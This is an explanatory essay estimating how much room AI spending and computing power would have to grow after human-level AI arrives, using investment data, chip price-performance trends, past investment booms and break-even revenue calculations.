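# How much room AI spending and computing power have left to grow after human-level AI arrives

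## What spending headroom is and why it might set the pace after human-level AI

Spending headroom is the factor by which the world could still raise its yearly spending on AI when AI reaches human level. It matters for forecasting what happens next because developers have improved their systems largely by buying more computing power, and they can keep doing so at the present rate only while they can raise more money.

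Human-level AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do essentially all cognitive work as well as a human professional, at a competitive cost. The takeoff is the period in which AI goes from human level to far beyond it, though some writers define it as starting earlier. For example, Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, measures the time from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them.

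Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, run and experiment on AI. People measure it in operations, or in the chips and gigawatts that supply them. Better algorithms get more out of the same chips, so forecasters also use effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If researchers find a way to train the same model with half the operations, effective compute doubles even with no new chips. These quantities grow so fast that people count the growth in orders of magnitude, each a factor of ten.

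The spending ceiling is the most the world could spend on AI in a year, given the size of the economy, the finance available and the returns investors expect. Then:

spending headroom = spending ceiling / actual spending when human-level AI arrives

Suppose AI spending stands at 1% of world output and the ceiling is 5%. Spending could then grow fivefold, so headroom is five. The International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) puts world output at $126.3 trillion in 2026, so spending would be about $1.3 trillion a year and the ceiling about $6.3 trillion. Capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets, here mainly data centers and the chips in them) at the largest cloud companies has been growing 70% a year, according to *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. At that rate, spending would multiply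 by 4.9 in three years, using up almost all the headroom. Economic growth raises the ceiling by 4% or 5% a year in dollar terms, which would delay reaching it by only a little over three months.

Compute headroom is the factor by which compute could grow within a stated number of years after human-level AI arrives, given limits on chips, power and building time as well as money. It can differ a good deal from spending headroom because new capacity takes time to build. A data center that draws a gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes, takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). A major upgrade to a fab, a factory that makes chips, takes about as long, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. So if investors quintupled their spending the week after human-level AI arrived, most of the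 new compute would still be two years away. Compute can also keep growing after spending reaches its ceiling, because the same money buys another batch of chips every year, and each batch does more per dollar than the last.

### The argument

The case for thinking that headroom sets the pace of takeoff runs as follows.

1. Much recent AI progress came from fast growth in compute.
2. Much of that growth in compute came from fast growth in spending.
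3. Spending on AI cannot outgrow the economy for long.
4. So if human-level AI arrives when spending is already near its ceiling, the largest source of quick further growth is nearly used up.

A slower takeoff follows only if nothing else steps in as a source of growth, and most of the disagreement is about that.

In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that if AGI arrived early, takeoff would probably be slower because there would be less of a "compute overhang", meaning computing power that developers could quickly obtain but do not yet use. A comment on the essay *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* similarly argues that rapid increases in investment drive part of the current pace, and that transformative AI may well arrive when investment has grown too large to scale up so quickly.

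Past trends give some support to premise 1, the link between compute and progress. Epoch AI calls the story "dominated by scale". The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, some 10,000-fold in all, and training with more compute has consistently produced better models. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) makes a similar case about the length of software task that AI agents can finish, which doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025 while compute also grew exponentially. But this correlation proves little by itself, because algorithms improved over the same years. The paper's forecast of long delays also depends on a model in which AI cannot improve its own software without more chips. If AI can do so, premise 1 could be true of the past and still be a poor guide to the takeoff.

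The premise about spending rests on two findings from Epoch AI. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and price-performance, the computing power a dollar buys, grows by a factor of 1.49. Dividing the first by the second implies that spending grows by a factor of about 1.7 a year, which matches the 70% growth in the cloud companies' accounts. The match is partly luck, because those companies also buy things other than AI chips. In orders of magnitude, computing power grows by about 0.40 a year, of which higher spending contributes about 0.23 and cheaper computing the rest. Spending contributes more to the growth of the largest training runs, since their cost has been rising by a factor of 3.5 a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned about $650 billion of capital spending for 2026, up from $359 billion in 2025 and $31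 billion a decade ago, according to Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026).

AI spending cannot outgrow the economy for long. The IMF expects the world economy to grow 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027 (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*). Epoch AI calculates that capital expenditure at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle would reach $770 billion in 2026 if it stayed on its trend of 70% growth a year. If that figure is used as a rough estimate of the world's AI spending and the trend continues, AI would take up all of world output in about ten years. Growth has to slow well before then. One sign that it might slow soon is that Epoch AI's *AI data centers* showed, in June 2026, the five companies' combined capital expenditure on course to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Past that point, the companies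 as a group have to borrow, sell shares or run down savings. This limits what they can fund from their own cash flow, but the world as a whole can afford a good deal more.

*Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025) estimates how fast compute would grow if funding stopped growing. The compute in a frontier training system has been growing by a factor of about 3.55 a year. With flat funding, it would grow only as fast as price-performance improves, by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Such systems might grow 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and another 2,000-fold increase would take 22 years at the slower rate. However, this slowdown assumes that AI has not become a transformative commercial success by about 2029, and human-level AI would presumably be one. The calculation is therefore good evidence about how flat funding would affect compute, but much weaker evidence that funding would stay flat after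 human-level AI arrived.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that most AI compute is outside the frontier labs, so a leading lab could grow for a while by taking over a larger share of existing chips. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. The conclusion in premise 4 therefore applies more firmly to the world total than to the first company to reach human-level AI.

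### Late arrival, and the main reply

People who accept this argument often also claim that if human-level AI arrives later, the economy will be richer and able to spend far more on it. The IMF projects world output of $158.4 trillion in 2031, a quarter more than in 2026. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, an attempt to state OpenAI's position as strongly as possible, lists sudden increases in the capital available for compute among the things that could make a later takeoff faster.

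But a richer economy is not enough to give more headroom, because growing wealth raises the ceiling on AI spending by only a few percent a year, and the level of actual spending matters much more. If investors keep spending at the ceiling throughout the 2030s, human-level AI in 2038 arrives with a headroom of one, no better than if it had arrived early with spending at the ceiling, although many more chips would already be installed. If investors instead lose heart around 2030 and spending settles at a fraction of what the world could afford, headroom would be large, and a breakthrough in 2038 might bring the money back quickly. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* makes the opposite pairing. It associates long timelines with investment that has already reached its maximum, and short timelines with investment that can still rise and so speed up the takeoff. The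 formula is compatible with both pairings, because headroom depends on what happens to spending in the years before arrival.

The main counterargument is that human-level AI may not need the extra spending. AI that can do the work of AI researchers might improve its own algorithms on existing chips (software-only acceleration), or AI and robots might build more robots, factories and power plants so fast that the old limits on production no longer apply (an industrial explosion). Davidson guesses that AI would go from human level to far beyond it in less than a year, mainly through software. OpenAI links early arrival with slow takeoff in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, but also acknowledges there that AGI able to speed up its own progress could bring major changes surprisingly quickly.

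These two replies affect the estimate differently. Software-only acceleration makes headroom less important without changing the figure. An industrial explosion changes the figure itself, because the spending ceiling rises several times faster if the economy grows several times faster, and compute headroom grows as more factories are built.

Sceptics answer that AI research also needs compute. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that reviewed Davidson's work, describes their view: the first few thousand AI researchers do whatever they can without a long training run or a new fab, and the rest sit idle until the run finishes and the fab is built. *How slower does takeoff go with 10x less compute* uses a similar model, in which research effort depends almost entirely on compute for experiments and extra labor adds less and less as automation proceeds. If that is right, headroom matters even for software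 progress, but it is an assumption, and nobody has yet observed human-level AI doing research with a fixed stock of chips. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, consider it plausible that progress between now and 2030 slows, continues at its current rate or accelerates dramatically, for example because AI speeds up AI research.

### What an estimate has to answer

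Estimating headroom, or checking someone else's estimate, requires answering these questions in order, because each answer depends on the one before.

1. How much of the growth in compute comes from spending, and how much from cheaper chips and other sources?
2. What is the spending ceiling, and how close to it will spending be at arrival?
3. How fast can the supply of AI chips grow, whatever the money on offer?
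4. How fast can builders add electricity and data centers?
5. How far would human-level AI itself loosen the limits on chips and power?
6. How much faster does AI improve for a given growth in compute?

With those in hand one can ask whether an early or a late arrival leaves more room.

As a running example, we assume that human-level AI arrives at the end of 2028, which is early but not unreasonable. In 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its forecasts to earlier dates. Before that change, one member's median forecast for an "Automated Coder", a milestone on the way to human-level AI, was late 2029. World output in 2028 would be about $138 trillion if it grows evenly between the IMF's figures for 2027 and 2031. With 5% of output still as a placeholder for the ceiling, the world could spend $6.9 trillion on AI that year.

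Nobody knows what actual spending will be in 2028, but two cases illustrate the possibilities. If it grows 70% a year from the $770 billion used above for 2026, it reaches $2.2 trillion. That is at the low end of the forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, whom Wachter quotes as expecting infrastructure spending of "multiple trillions a year by 2028 or 2029". Headroom would then be 3.1, and growth at the same pace would use it up in a little over two years, about the time it takes to build a large data center. If spending instead stalls at $770 billion, headroom is about nine. The ceiling is the same in both cases, so the difference of nearly a factor of three comes from investors' decisions in the two years before human-level AI arrives.

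## Separating the sources of growth in AI compute

Compute grows for several reasons at once, and some of them will run out. To forecast growth after human-level AI arrives, one can split the past growth rate into factors that multiply together and ask how long each can continue. The simplest split is:

growth in compute = growth in spending × growth in price-performance × growth in the share of chips given to the use in question

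If spending doubles in a year, a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing power, and the share of compute going to a given use stays the same, compute for that use grows by a factor of 2.8. The share matters only for questions about one developer, one training run or one purpose such as research, and it can never exceed 100%. Once spending reaches its ceiling, it can grow only as fast as the economy. Improvements in price-performance have no fixed end, though they can slow down.

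### Spending times price-performance

Vladimir Nesov's forecast in *Slowdown After 2028* depends on this split. The table lists the computing power of the training systems the forecast is based on in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (the usual AI chip of 2023 and 2024) that would provide the same computing power.

| Year | Training system | H100-equivalents | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
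| 2022 | 24,000 A100 chips, used for GPT-4 | 7,200 | not given |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100 chips | 100,000 | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips at OpenAI's Abilene site | 1.1 million | $22–28 billion |
| 2028 | Projection | 15 million | $140 billion |

From 2022 to 2026 compute grows about 150-fold, which Nesov rounds up to 160-fold, or 3.55x a year. Nesov compared the 2024 and 2026 systems to find out how much of this growth came from cheaper computing. Including buildings, networking and everything else, an H100 cost about $45,000. A Blackwell chip costs about $55,000 and does 2.5 times as much computing, so one H100's worth of computing now costs about $22,000. The price halved in two years, so price-performance grew about 1.4x a year. Over the same two years, the cost of a whole system rose 2.35x a year.

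Multiplying 2.35 by 1.4 gives 3.3, slightly less than 3.55, because the costs cover only the last two years, when compute grew a little more slowly than over the full four. Dividing 3.55 by 1.4 gives spending growth of about 2.5x a year for the whole period. Measured in orders of magnitude, spending then accounted for about three quarters of the growth. Epoch AI found nearly the same proportion using the 500 or so machines in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). The performance of the leading ones grew 2.5x a year while their hardware cost doubled each year, so price-performance improved 1.25x a year. For the world's AI chip sales as a whole, spending accounts for a bit under 60% of the growth. If spending stopped growing, compute growth would therefore slow more for the largest systems than for the world as a whole.

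Six years of growth at 3.55x a year do give Nesov's factor of 2,000, and another factor of 2,000 at 1.4x a year takes ln(2,000) / ln(1.4) = 22.6 years. This time is quite sensitive to the second growth rate. It falls to 19 years at Epoch AI's rate of 1.49x a year for price-performance, and rises to 29 years at the 1.3x mentioned in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, Epoch AI, 2026).

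Epoch AI projected that Abilene would reach about 1.0 million H100-equivalents in November 2026, so Nesov's figure from spring 2025 was about right. The largest planned site on Epoch AI's list is Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028. Nesov's trend would give about 4.8 million by that date, at a cost of nearly $70 billion. At Nesov's prices, Hyperion would cost between $55 billion and $80 billion, depending on how much cheaper chips get by then, so the spending is roughly on trend, though the compute is a little behind.

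The forecast for the end of 2028 looks harder to meet. A system of 15 million H100-equivalents would be four times the size of Hyperion, and nothing on the list is close to that size. A commenter under Nesov's post already doubted the date in 2025 and suggested that 5-gigawatt data centers for a single AI company would appear between 2029 and 2031. Money may not be the obstacle. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports a planned total four times the price of Nesov's 2028 system, though that total covers all of the company's compute, not a single system.

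### Chip efficiency times chip area times share

Another commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* started from the factories instead of the money:

training compute = computing power per square millimeter of chip × square millimeters produced × share of chips used in the run × training time

The commenter estimated that in the three years after 2025 the first three factors would grow by 1.35x, 1.65x and 1.5x a year, with training time unchanged. Together these give growth of about 3.3x a year, close to Nesov's 3.55x. The two methods give different forecasts for what happens after the boom ends.

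| Factor | Growth per year in the boom | Growth per year afterwards | What uses it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| *First method* | | | |
| Spending | 2.5x | 1.0x | The spending ceiling |
| Price-performance | 1.4x | 1.4x | No fixed limit |
| **Product** | **3.55x** | **1.4x** | |
| *Second method* | | | |
| Computing power per chip area | 1.35x | 1.2x | No fixed limit |
| Chip area produced | 1.65x | 1.3x | Spare capacity in existing fabs |
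| Share used in the run | 1.5x | 1.0x | Reaching the largest feasible share |
| **Product** | **3.3x** | **1.56x** | |

The gap between 1.4x and 1.56x a year compounds, so another factor of 2,000 takes 17 years at the faster rate instead of 22.6.

Both formulas describe the same chips, so their results can differ only because of different assumptions about money. If spending is flat and compute still grows 1.56x a year, each dollar must buy 1.56x as much compute as the year before. Better chips provide 1.2x of that. To provide the rest, the price of a square millimeter of chip would have to fall by almost a quarter every year.

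The commenter's first explanation was profit margins. Nvidia charges far more for its chips than they cost to make, and Nesov's calculation holds those margins fixed, though a slump in demand growth would presumably reduce them. The reply was that margins make up at most 60% of the cost of a training system, and reach that level only if 90% of the server price is profit. Removing them entirely would provide a one-time gain of 2.5 times as much compute for the same money, which at 1.4x growth a year saves 2.8 years out of 22.5. A later comment put Nvidia's margin at only about 25% of the cost of a data center, so removing it would save less than one year. If margins shrink before 2029, the extra compute arrives during the boom, which makes the slowdown afterwards look sharper. The reply also expressed doubt that chip area would get cheaper to produce, since manufacturing is getting more complicated.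 The commenter agreed that margins could not explain the whole gap.

Nesov then partly conceded the point about spending. The largest investment projects of the dot-com bubble cost $19–26 billion in 2025 dollars, and 25 years later the biggest technology companies could each afford about $80 billion a year, three or four times as much. If AI companies follow a similar path after a crash around 2030, the largest training system of 2050 might cost $840 billion instead of $140 billion. Spending would then grow by a little under 1.1x a year. Multiplying that by 1.4x for price-performance gives about 1.55x, which both sides accepted as a plausible rate for 2028 to 2045.

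Both sides assumed that no transformative AI appears before 2045, so the 1.4x to 1.55x a year in the running example is only a baseline. It is how fast the largest systems would grow through ordinary technical progress and a slowly growing budget if human-level AI didn't change how people make chips. The baseline could also be too high. One participant pointed out that chips improve because companies spend increasing amounts on designing them, so flat chip sales might slow gains in price-performance. The reply was that the 1.4x is only a reference point from past decades, and that much of the research the current boom is paying for has not yet led to better chips.

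The first method works better for a single developer, because a company's budget limits how many chips it can buy long before the world's output does. The second has an advantage for the world total, because it shows where factories become the limit. It can also be checked against sales data. The commenter's estimates imply that the computing power of new chips grows 2.2x a year (1.35 × 1.65), while Epoch AI measures 2.5x. The computing power of the largest data center has been growing about 3.3x a year, which leaves about 1.3x for its rising share of new computing power. The commenter estimated 1.5x, so the part of recent growth that is sure to end is somewhat smaller than the commenter thought.

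### One-time gains from moving chips

A developer can get more compute for its research by taking chips from another use. This is the fastest kind of growth because nothing new has to be built, but each chip can be moved to research only once.

Some of the growth in AI compute comes from shifting existing chip production to AI. The commenter estimates that in 2025 AI used only 5–10% of the most advanced production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most leading chips. AI companies could therefore take over capacity that would otherwise go to phones and other devices, as fast as suppliers could provide the memory and packaging that AI chips need. Once AI chips take up most of those lines, their output can grow only as fast as new chip factories open.

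Longer training runs are another one-time gain. Nesov assumes runs of three and a half months. Running the same chips for seven months would double the compute used to train one model, but a developer that kept doubling the length of its runs would soon be releasing models trained with years-old methods.

After human-level AI arrives, the most tempting move would be from serving customers to research. What this could yield depends on how a company divides its compute today:

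- OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Moving everything to research would double its research compute.
- Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on serving customers in 2025, by Epoch AI's reckoning, so the same move would have given it a factor of 1.7. In the first half of 2026 serving customers took less than a third of its compute bill, as Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports. That leaves a factor of at most 1.5.
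- The Chinese company Z.ai spent 95% of its compute budget on research in the first half of 2025, so it had almost nothing left to move.

No company would find it easy to move all its compute from serving customers to research. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion and its compute bill was $8.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). If it stopped serving customers, it would lose the income that pays for its chips and would have to persuade investors to cover the bill. Another obstacle is that Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models through their own cloud services, which use roughly 10% of the compute that Anthropic pays for. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that a developer may not be able to redirect chips used this way to research.

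The leading developer could also take over chips from other companies. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, out of perhaps 16 million in operation worldwide. If a government had merged the five largest Western developers at that point, the combined project would have had 6.1 million, or 3.5 times as many as OpenAI alone. The worldwide total was about nine times OpenAI's.

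These factors will probably be smaller by the end of 2028. If OpenAI's compute keeps growing 4x a year while the world's stock grows 2.6x to 3x a year, OpenAI will use 25% to 40% of the world's AI compute when human-level AI arrives. Taking over every other AI chip would then multiply its compute by only 2.5 to 4.

A realistic gain in the first year is lower still. Suppose a developer raises research from half of its compute to three quarters, a factor of 1.5, and also rents other companies' chips. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, which was equal to a quarter of all the compute Anthropic had at the end of 2025. If such deals add between 25% and 100% to the developer's total compute, its research compute grows by a factor of about two to three. At OpenAI's recent pace of growth, that increase would take six to ten months.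 Gaining it sooner could matter a good deal if AI begins to improve itself during those months, but it would not sustain a takeoff lasting several years.

### Stock and flow

The stock of chips in operation keeps growing for some years after companies' yearly additions level off.

Suppose companies have been doubling the computing power they add each year, and each chip lasts five years. In the last five years they added 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 units, so the stock is 31. If additions then stay at 16 a year, the stock will reach 80 units after four years (five batches of 16), 2.6 times its earlier size. In the fifth year it stops growing, since 16 units arrive and 16 wear out.

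Assuming flat additions is more pessimistic than assuming flat spending, because the same money buys better chips every year. The middle column of the next table assumes that chip sales grow 2.5x a year, the rate Epoch AI measures, until spending goes flat, and that price-performance then improves 1.4x a year. Each entry gives the size of the stock as a multiple of its size when growth in additions or spending stops. The last column shows the stock if that growth continued instead.

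| Years later | Additions had doubled yearly, then stay flat | Additions had grown 2.5x a year, then spending stays flat | Additions keep growing 2.5x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 6.6 | 39 |

In the running example, suppose spending has already reached its ceiling when human-level AI arrives at the end of 2028, so spending headroom is one. The world's compute would still triple by the end of 2030 and grow 6.6-fold by the end of 2032, which makes compute headroom over four years 6.6. That growth is substantial, though far below the 39-fold growth of an uninterrupted boom.

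Most of the increase comes from momentum. The faster additions were growing before they levelled off, the smaller the old stock is compared with a single new batch, and the more the stock grows afterwards. Chip lifetime also matters more than it does today. Epoch AI leaves retirements out of its sales data, saying they make little difference while sales are growing quickly, and notes that people disagree about how long the hardware lasts. If chips lasted three years, the stock in the simple example would grow only 1.7x and stop growing after two years.

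### Current growth rates and how people misread them

The latest figures differ mainly because they measure different things. Growth in newly sold chips has slowed to 2.5x a year from about 6x in 2023, when ChatGPT set off the boom, according to Epoch AI. Hints of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and might reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. An earlier Epoch AI estimate found that the total stock grew about 3.3x a year from 2022. The stock cannot grow faster than additions for long, so if new chips keep growing 2.5x a year, the stock will eventually grow at about that rate too. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports 2.6x growth in compute capacity over a year as of November 2026, and 4.6x growth in the capacity to run AI agents. The second measure accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as raw speed, so it is probably the better guide to how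 many AI workers the world could run.

The leading developers are growing faster. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI went from 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million two years later. Anthropic spent 3.8 times as much on compute in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier. The record for computing power in a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3x a year. Epoch AI finds that the record for electrical power doubles only every ten months, because newer chips do more computation per watt.

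A common error is to extend a one-time gain as if it were a trend. If OpenAI's compute kept growing 4x a year while the world's stock grew 2.6x a year, then by about the end of 2030 OpenAI would need more AI chips than existed. Long before then, its growth has to slow to the world's rate or raise that rate. The same limit applies to forecasts based on the largest data center or training run. Forecasters can avoid the error by dividing the developer's growth by the world's and treating the quotient (here about 1.5x a year) as temporary.

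People also confuse the compute used in one training run with the world's total stock. The training compute of notable models has grown 4.1x a year since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, and applying that rate to all the world's chips greatly overestimates the number of AI workers in 2030. Using Nesov's 1.4x a year instead gives too low an estimate. That rate is for a new training system bought at a constant price, which would be 3.8 times as powerful after four years, whereas the stock in the table above grows 6.6-fold on the same assumption about price-performance.

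The compute used in a single training run can also grow faster than both for a while. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments rather than the final training of its models. A developer that wanted one very large model could therefore move chips from experiments to that model's training. This means the share of chips in the largest run, which Davidson's model tracks separately, can rise quickly even when the number of chips does not.

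## Estimating the most the world could spend on AI

Every estimate of the most the world could spend on AI is indirect, because nobody can observe a ceiling until spending reaches it. Current spending is easier to measure, but published figures count different things. Dividing the ceiling by current spending gives a meaningful measure of headroom only if both count the same things, so it helps to decide first which spending to count.

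### Current spending

TrendForce, a market research firm, adds up the capital expenditure of nine cloud companies: Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers' 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) reports TrendForce's October 2026 forecast. Gartner, another research firm, counts all buyers' spending on AI infrastructure and gets a much higher total, according to EconoTimes' *Gartner Forecasts Global AI Spending Will Reach $4.05 Trillion in 2027* (2026). *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) counts only the five largest US companies. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) and Epoch AI start from national statistics to estimate investment inside the United States.

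| Estimate | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| TrendForce | $957 billion in 2026, over $1.5 trillion in 2027 | All capital expenditure of nine US and Chinese companies |
| Wachter and Wachter | $755 billion in 2026, $1.09 trillion in 2027 | All capital expenditure of five US companies |
| Gartner | $1.56 trillion in 2026, $2.40 trillion in 2027 | AI infrastructure only, all buyers worldwide |
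| Furman, total | $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of US GDP | US investment in data centers, computers and communications equipment |
| Furman, above trend | 1.3% of US GDP in the third quarter of 2026 | The same, minus what the 2015–2022 trend would have given |
| Epoch AI | About 0.8% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026 | US data center construction, above-trend computer spending and data center networking |

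Some of these gaps come from whether spending is divided by US or world output. The nine companies' $957 billion is about 0.8% of world output but nearly 3% of US GDP. Wachter and Wachter divide worldwide spending by US GDP, which gives 2.4% for 2026, and they warn that the ratio is only approximate. Comparing that 2.4% with a ceiling expressed as a share of world output would overstate spending relative to the ceiling by a factor of about four.

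Company totals also include spending that has little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. The five US companies spent $155 billion in 2022, before the boom. Furman and Epoch AI try to remove ordinary computer purchases by subtracting the earlier trend, which works only if companies would otherwise have stayed on that trend. If companies have cut back on other equipment to pay for AI, the method underestimates AI spending.

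Gartner's total is higher than TrendForce's even though it leaves out warehouses. Their 2026 figures for AI servers are close, at $528 billion and $479 billion, so most of the gap must come from the other items and buyers that Gartner includes.

The AI boom can look small in US growth figures because much of the spending goes on imports, which don't add to US GDP. Furman estimates that imports make up 75% of the above-trend spending, so spending of 1.3% of GDP has raised GDP by only about 0.3%. An estimate of how much AI spending can still grow should include imports, because imported chips add as much computing power as chips made in the US.

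From here on, the running example uses TrendForce's total instead of the $770 billion for five companies. That total includes some non-AI spending and leaves out many smaller buyers, but these errors partly cancel. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, gives a similar figure of almost $1 trillion for worldwide data center spending in 2026.

TrendForce expects spending to grow 60% in 2027, to about 1.1% of world output. If it kept growing at that rate, it would reach $2.4 trillion in 2028, $3.8 trillion in 2029 and $6.1 trillion in 2030, and would pass 5% of world output about three and a half years after 2027. With Gartner's total and 53% growth rate, it would pass 5% in 2.7 years. Some of this growth comes from higher prices, since TrendForce expects AI server revenue to rise more than 90% in 2027 but shipments to rise only 36%.

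### Past booms and mobilizations

One way to estimate a ceiling on AI spending is to find the largest share of output that a country has put into a single technology. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), a Brookings Institution paper, projects that the US will spend $10.3 trillion on AI data centers, their equipment and their power supply from 2025 to 2032. That averages 3.63% of US GDP a year, more than any of the earlier booms in the paper.

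| US investment or program | Share of US GDP per year |
|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, at its peak | 0.4% |
| NASA, at the peak of the Apollo program | 0.8% |
| Telecoms and fiber, 1996–2003 | 1.1% |
| Electrification, 1905–1925 | 1.1% |
| Interstate highways, 1956–1973 | 1.6% |
| Railroads, 1870–1890 | 2.24% |
| AI data centers, 2025–2032 (projection) | 3.63% |

The figures for the two government programs come from Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get*. The railroad and telecoms figures come from the September version of Van Nieuwerburgh's paper, as given in EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026). The electrification and highway figures come from Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft.

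These numbers are rough. Between the two versions, the telecoms figure rose from 0.8% to 1.1% for the same years, and the AI projection rose from 2.8% to 3.63%. Van Nieuwerburgh has said that the historical figures were calculated on different bases and that the railroad figure may be too low because it leaves out locomotives and rolling stock. The historical figures are also averages over many years, but a ceiling for a single year should be compared with peaks. Wachter and Wachter put the telecoms peak at about 1.5% of GDP.

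A bigger problem is that the table shows what people chose to spend. Railroad companies stopped building when they ran out of promising routes or willing lenders, though the economy could presumably have supported more. So past booms are better evidence that the world can spend a given share than that it can't spend more.

AI spending might be harder to sustain than railroad spending was, because AI companies have to keep buying chips just to maintain what they have. Computing equipment makes up about two thirds of the cost of an AI campus, and Wachter and Wachter assume that it lasts about four years, while a railroad company could use its track for decades.

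Spending could also exceed the 3.63%. Developers plan 527 gigawatts of new US capacity, of which Van Nieuwerburgh's model has 183 finished by 2032, 117 finished later, and 227 never built. At the paper's cost of $41 billion per gigawatt, finishing all 527 by 2032 would take about 7.6% of US GDP a year, roughly twice the central projection, though announcing a data center costs little.

Wartime mobilization gives a far higher figure. At the peak of the Second World War, the United States spent roughly 40% of its output on defense. This shows that a rich country can redirect that much within a few years if its government rations consumer goods, raises taxes and borrows heavily. But hardly any existing factory could switch to making advanced chips the way car factories switched to making tanks. The wartime share is therefore an estimate of the most that politics might allow, and a poor guide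 to how much compute the money would buy.

All these figures are shares of US output, and the US economy is about a quarter of the world's. If the United States spent 3.63% of its GDP on AI and other countries spent nothing, the total would be about 1% of world output. If the whole world matched the railroad boom's 2.24%, it would spend $3.1 trillion in 2028. The placeholder used so far, 5% of world output, would be $6.9 trillion, or about a fifth of US GDP. American companies could not spend that much without customers and investors from the rest of the world.

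### The revenue needed to break even

Investors will stop raising their spending if they no longer expect the revenue to cover it. Wachter and Wachter assume that AI equipment loses 25% of its value each year and that investors want a 15% return. Then:

yearly profit needed before depreciation = (15% + 25%) × value of installed equipment

Suppose companies spend a steady $1 a year on equipment, and a quarter of their equipment wears out each year. Its value settles at $4, where the new dollar replaces what wears out, and the companies need $1.60 of profit a year. If spending instead grows 60% a year, most of the equipment is new and its value is only $1.88 per dollar of current spending, so $0.75 of profit per dollar is enough. A boom therefore looks much more affordable while spending is still growing, and the profit needed per dollar of spending more than doubles after spending levels off.

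Forecasts of AI revenue fall well short of what this requires. Gartner estimates that data center owners need $8.5 trillion through 2030 but will get at most $3.6 trillion in AI-linked revenue, according to EconoTimes. Tunguz, in *The 4 trillion dollar AI data center debt wave*, calculates that AI revenue would have to grow 55% a year for five years to rise from about $150 billion a year to $1.35 trillion. By the formula above, even $1.35 trillion a year would support steady spending of only $840 billion a year, less than the nine cloud companies already spend, and only if the data centers cost nothing to run.

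Taken literally, this puts the ceiling below current spending, but some of the capital expenditure serves advertising, shopping and ordinary cloud business, which bring in their own revenue. More importantly, forecasts like these are for AI that falls well short of human level.

The potential market for human-level AI is most of what the world pays people to do. Davidson notes that about half of world output goes to human labor, which would be $69 trillion in 2028. Steady AI spending of $6.9 trillion a year would need $11 trillion of profit, or 16% of the world's labor income. Spending twice as much would need 32%.

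How much of the value of human-level AI the companies selling it could capture depends on competition. If several of them sell nearly the same service, prices fall toward the cost of running it, and customers get most of the benefit. Human-level AI could then be worth tens of trillions of dollars a year while these companies struggle to earn back what they spent. A company well ahead of the others could charge more, which is partly why they are all spending so much now.

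### What companies' investment implies

Wachter and Wachter work backward from what companies are spending to calculate how productive AI would have to be to justify it.

The five US companies' spending from 2024 to 2027 adds up to $2,452 billion. Before the boom they spent $155 billion a year, which at 25% depreciation would maintain $620 billion of equipment. Suppose AI then becomes *g* times as productive, so that companies want *g* times as much equipment. Over four years, they have to replace what wears out of the old stock in the first year, buy the additional equipment, and then replace what wears out of the larger stock for three years:

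620 × [0.25 + (*g* − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × *g*] = 2,452

This gives *g* = 2.7. If AI has become less than 2.7 times as productive, the companies are losing money on the investment.

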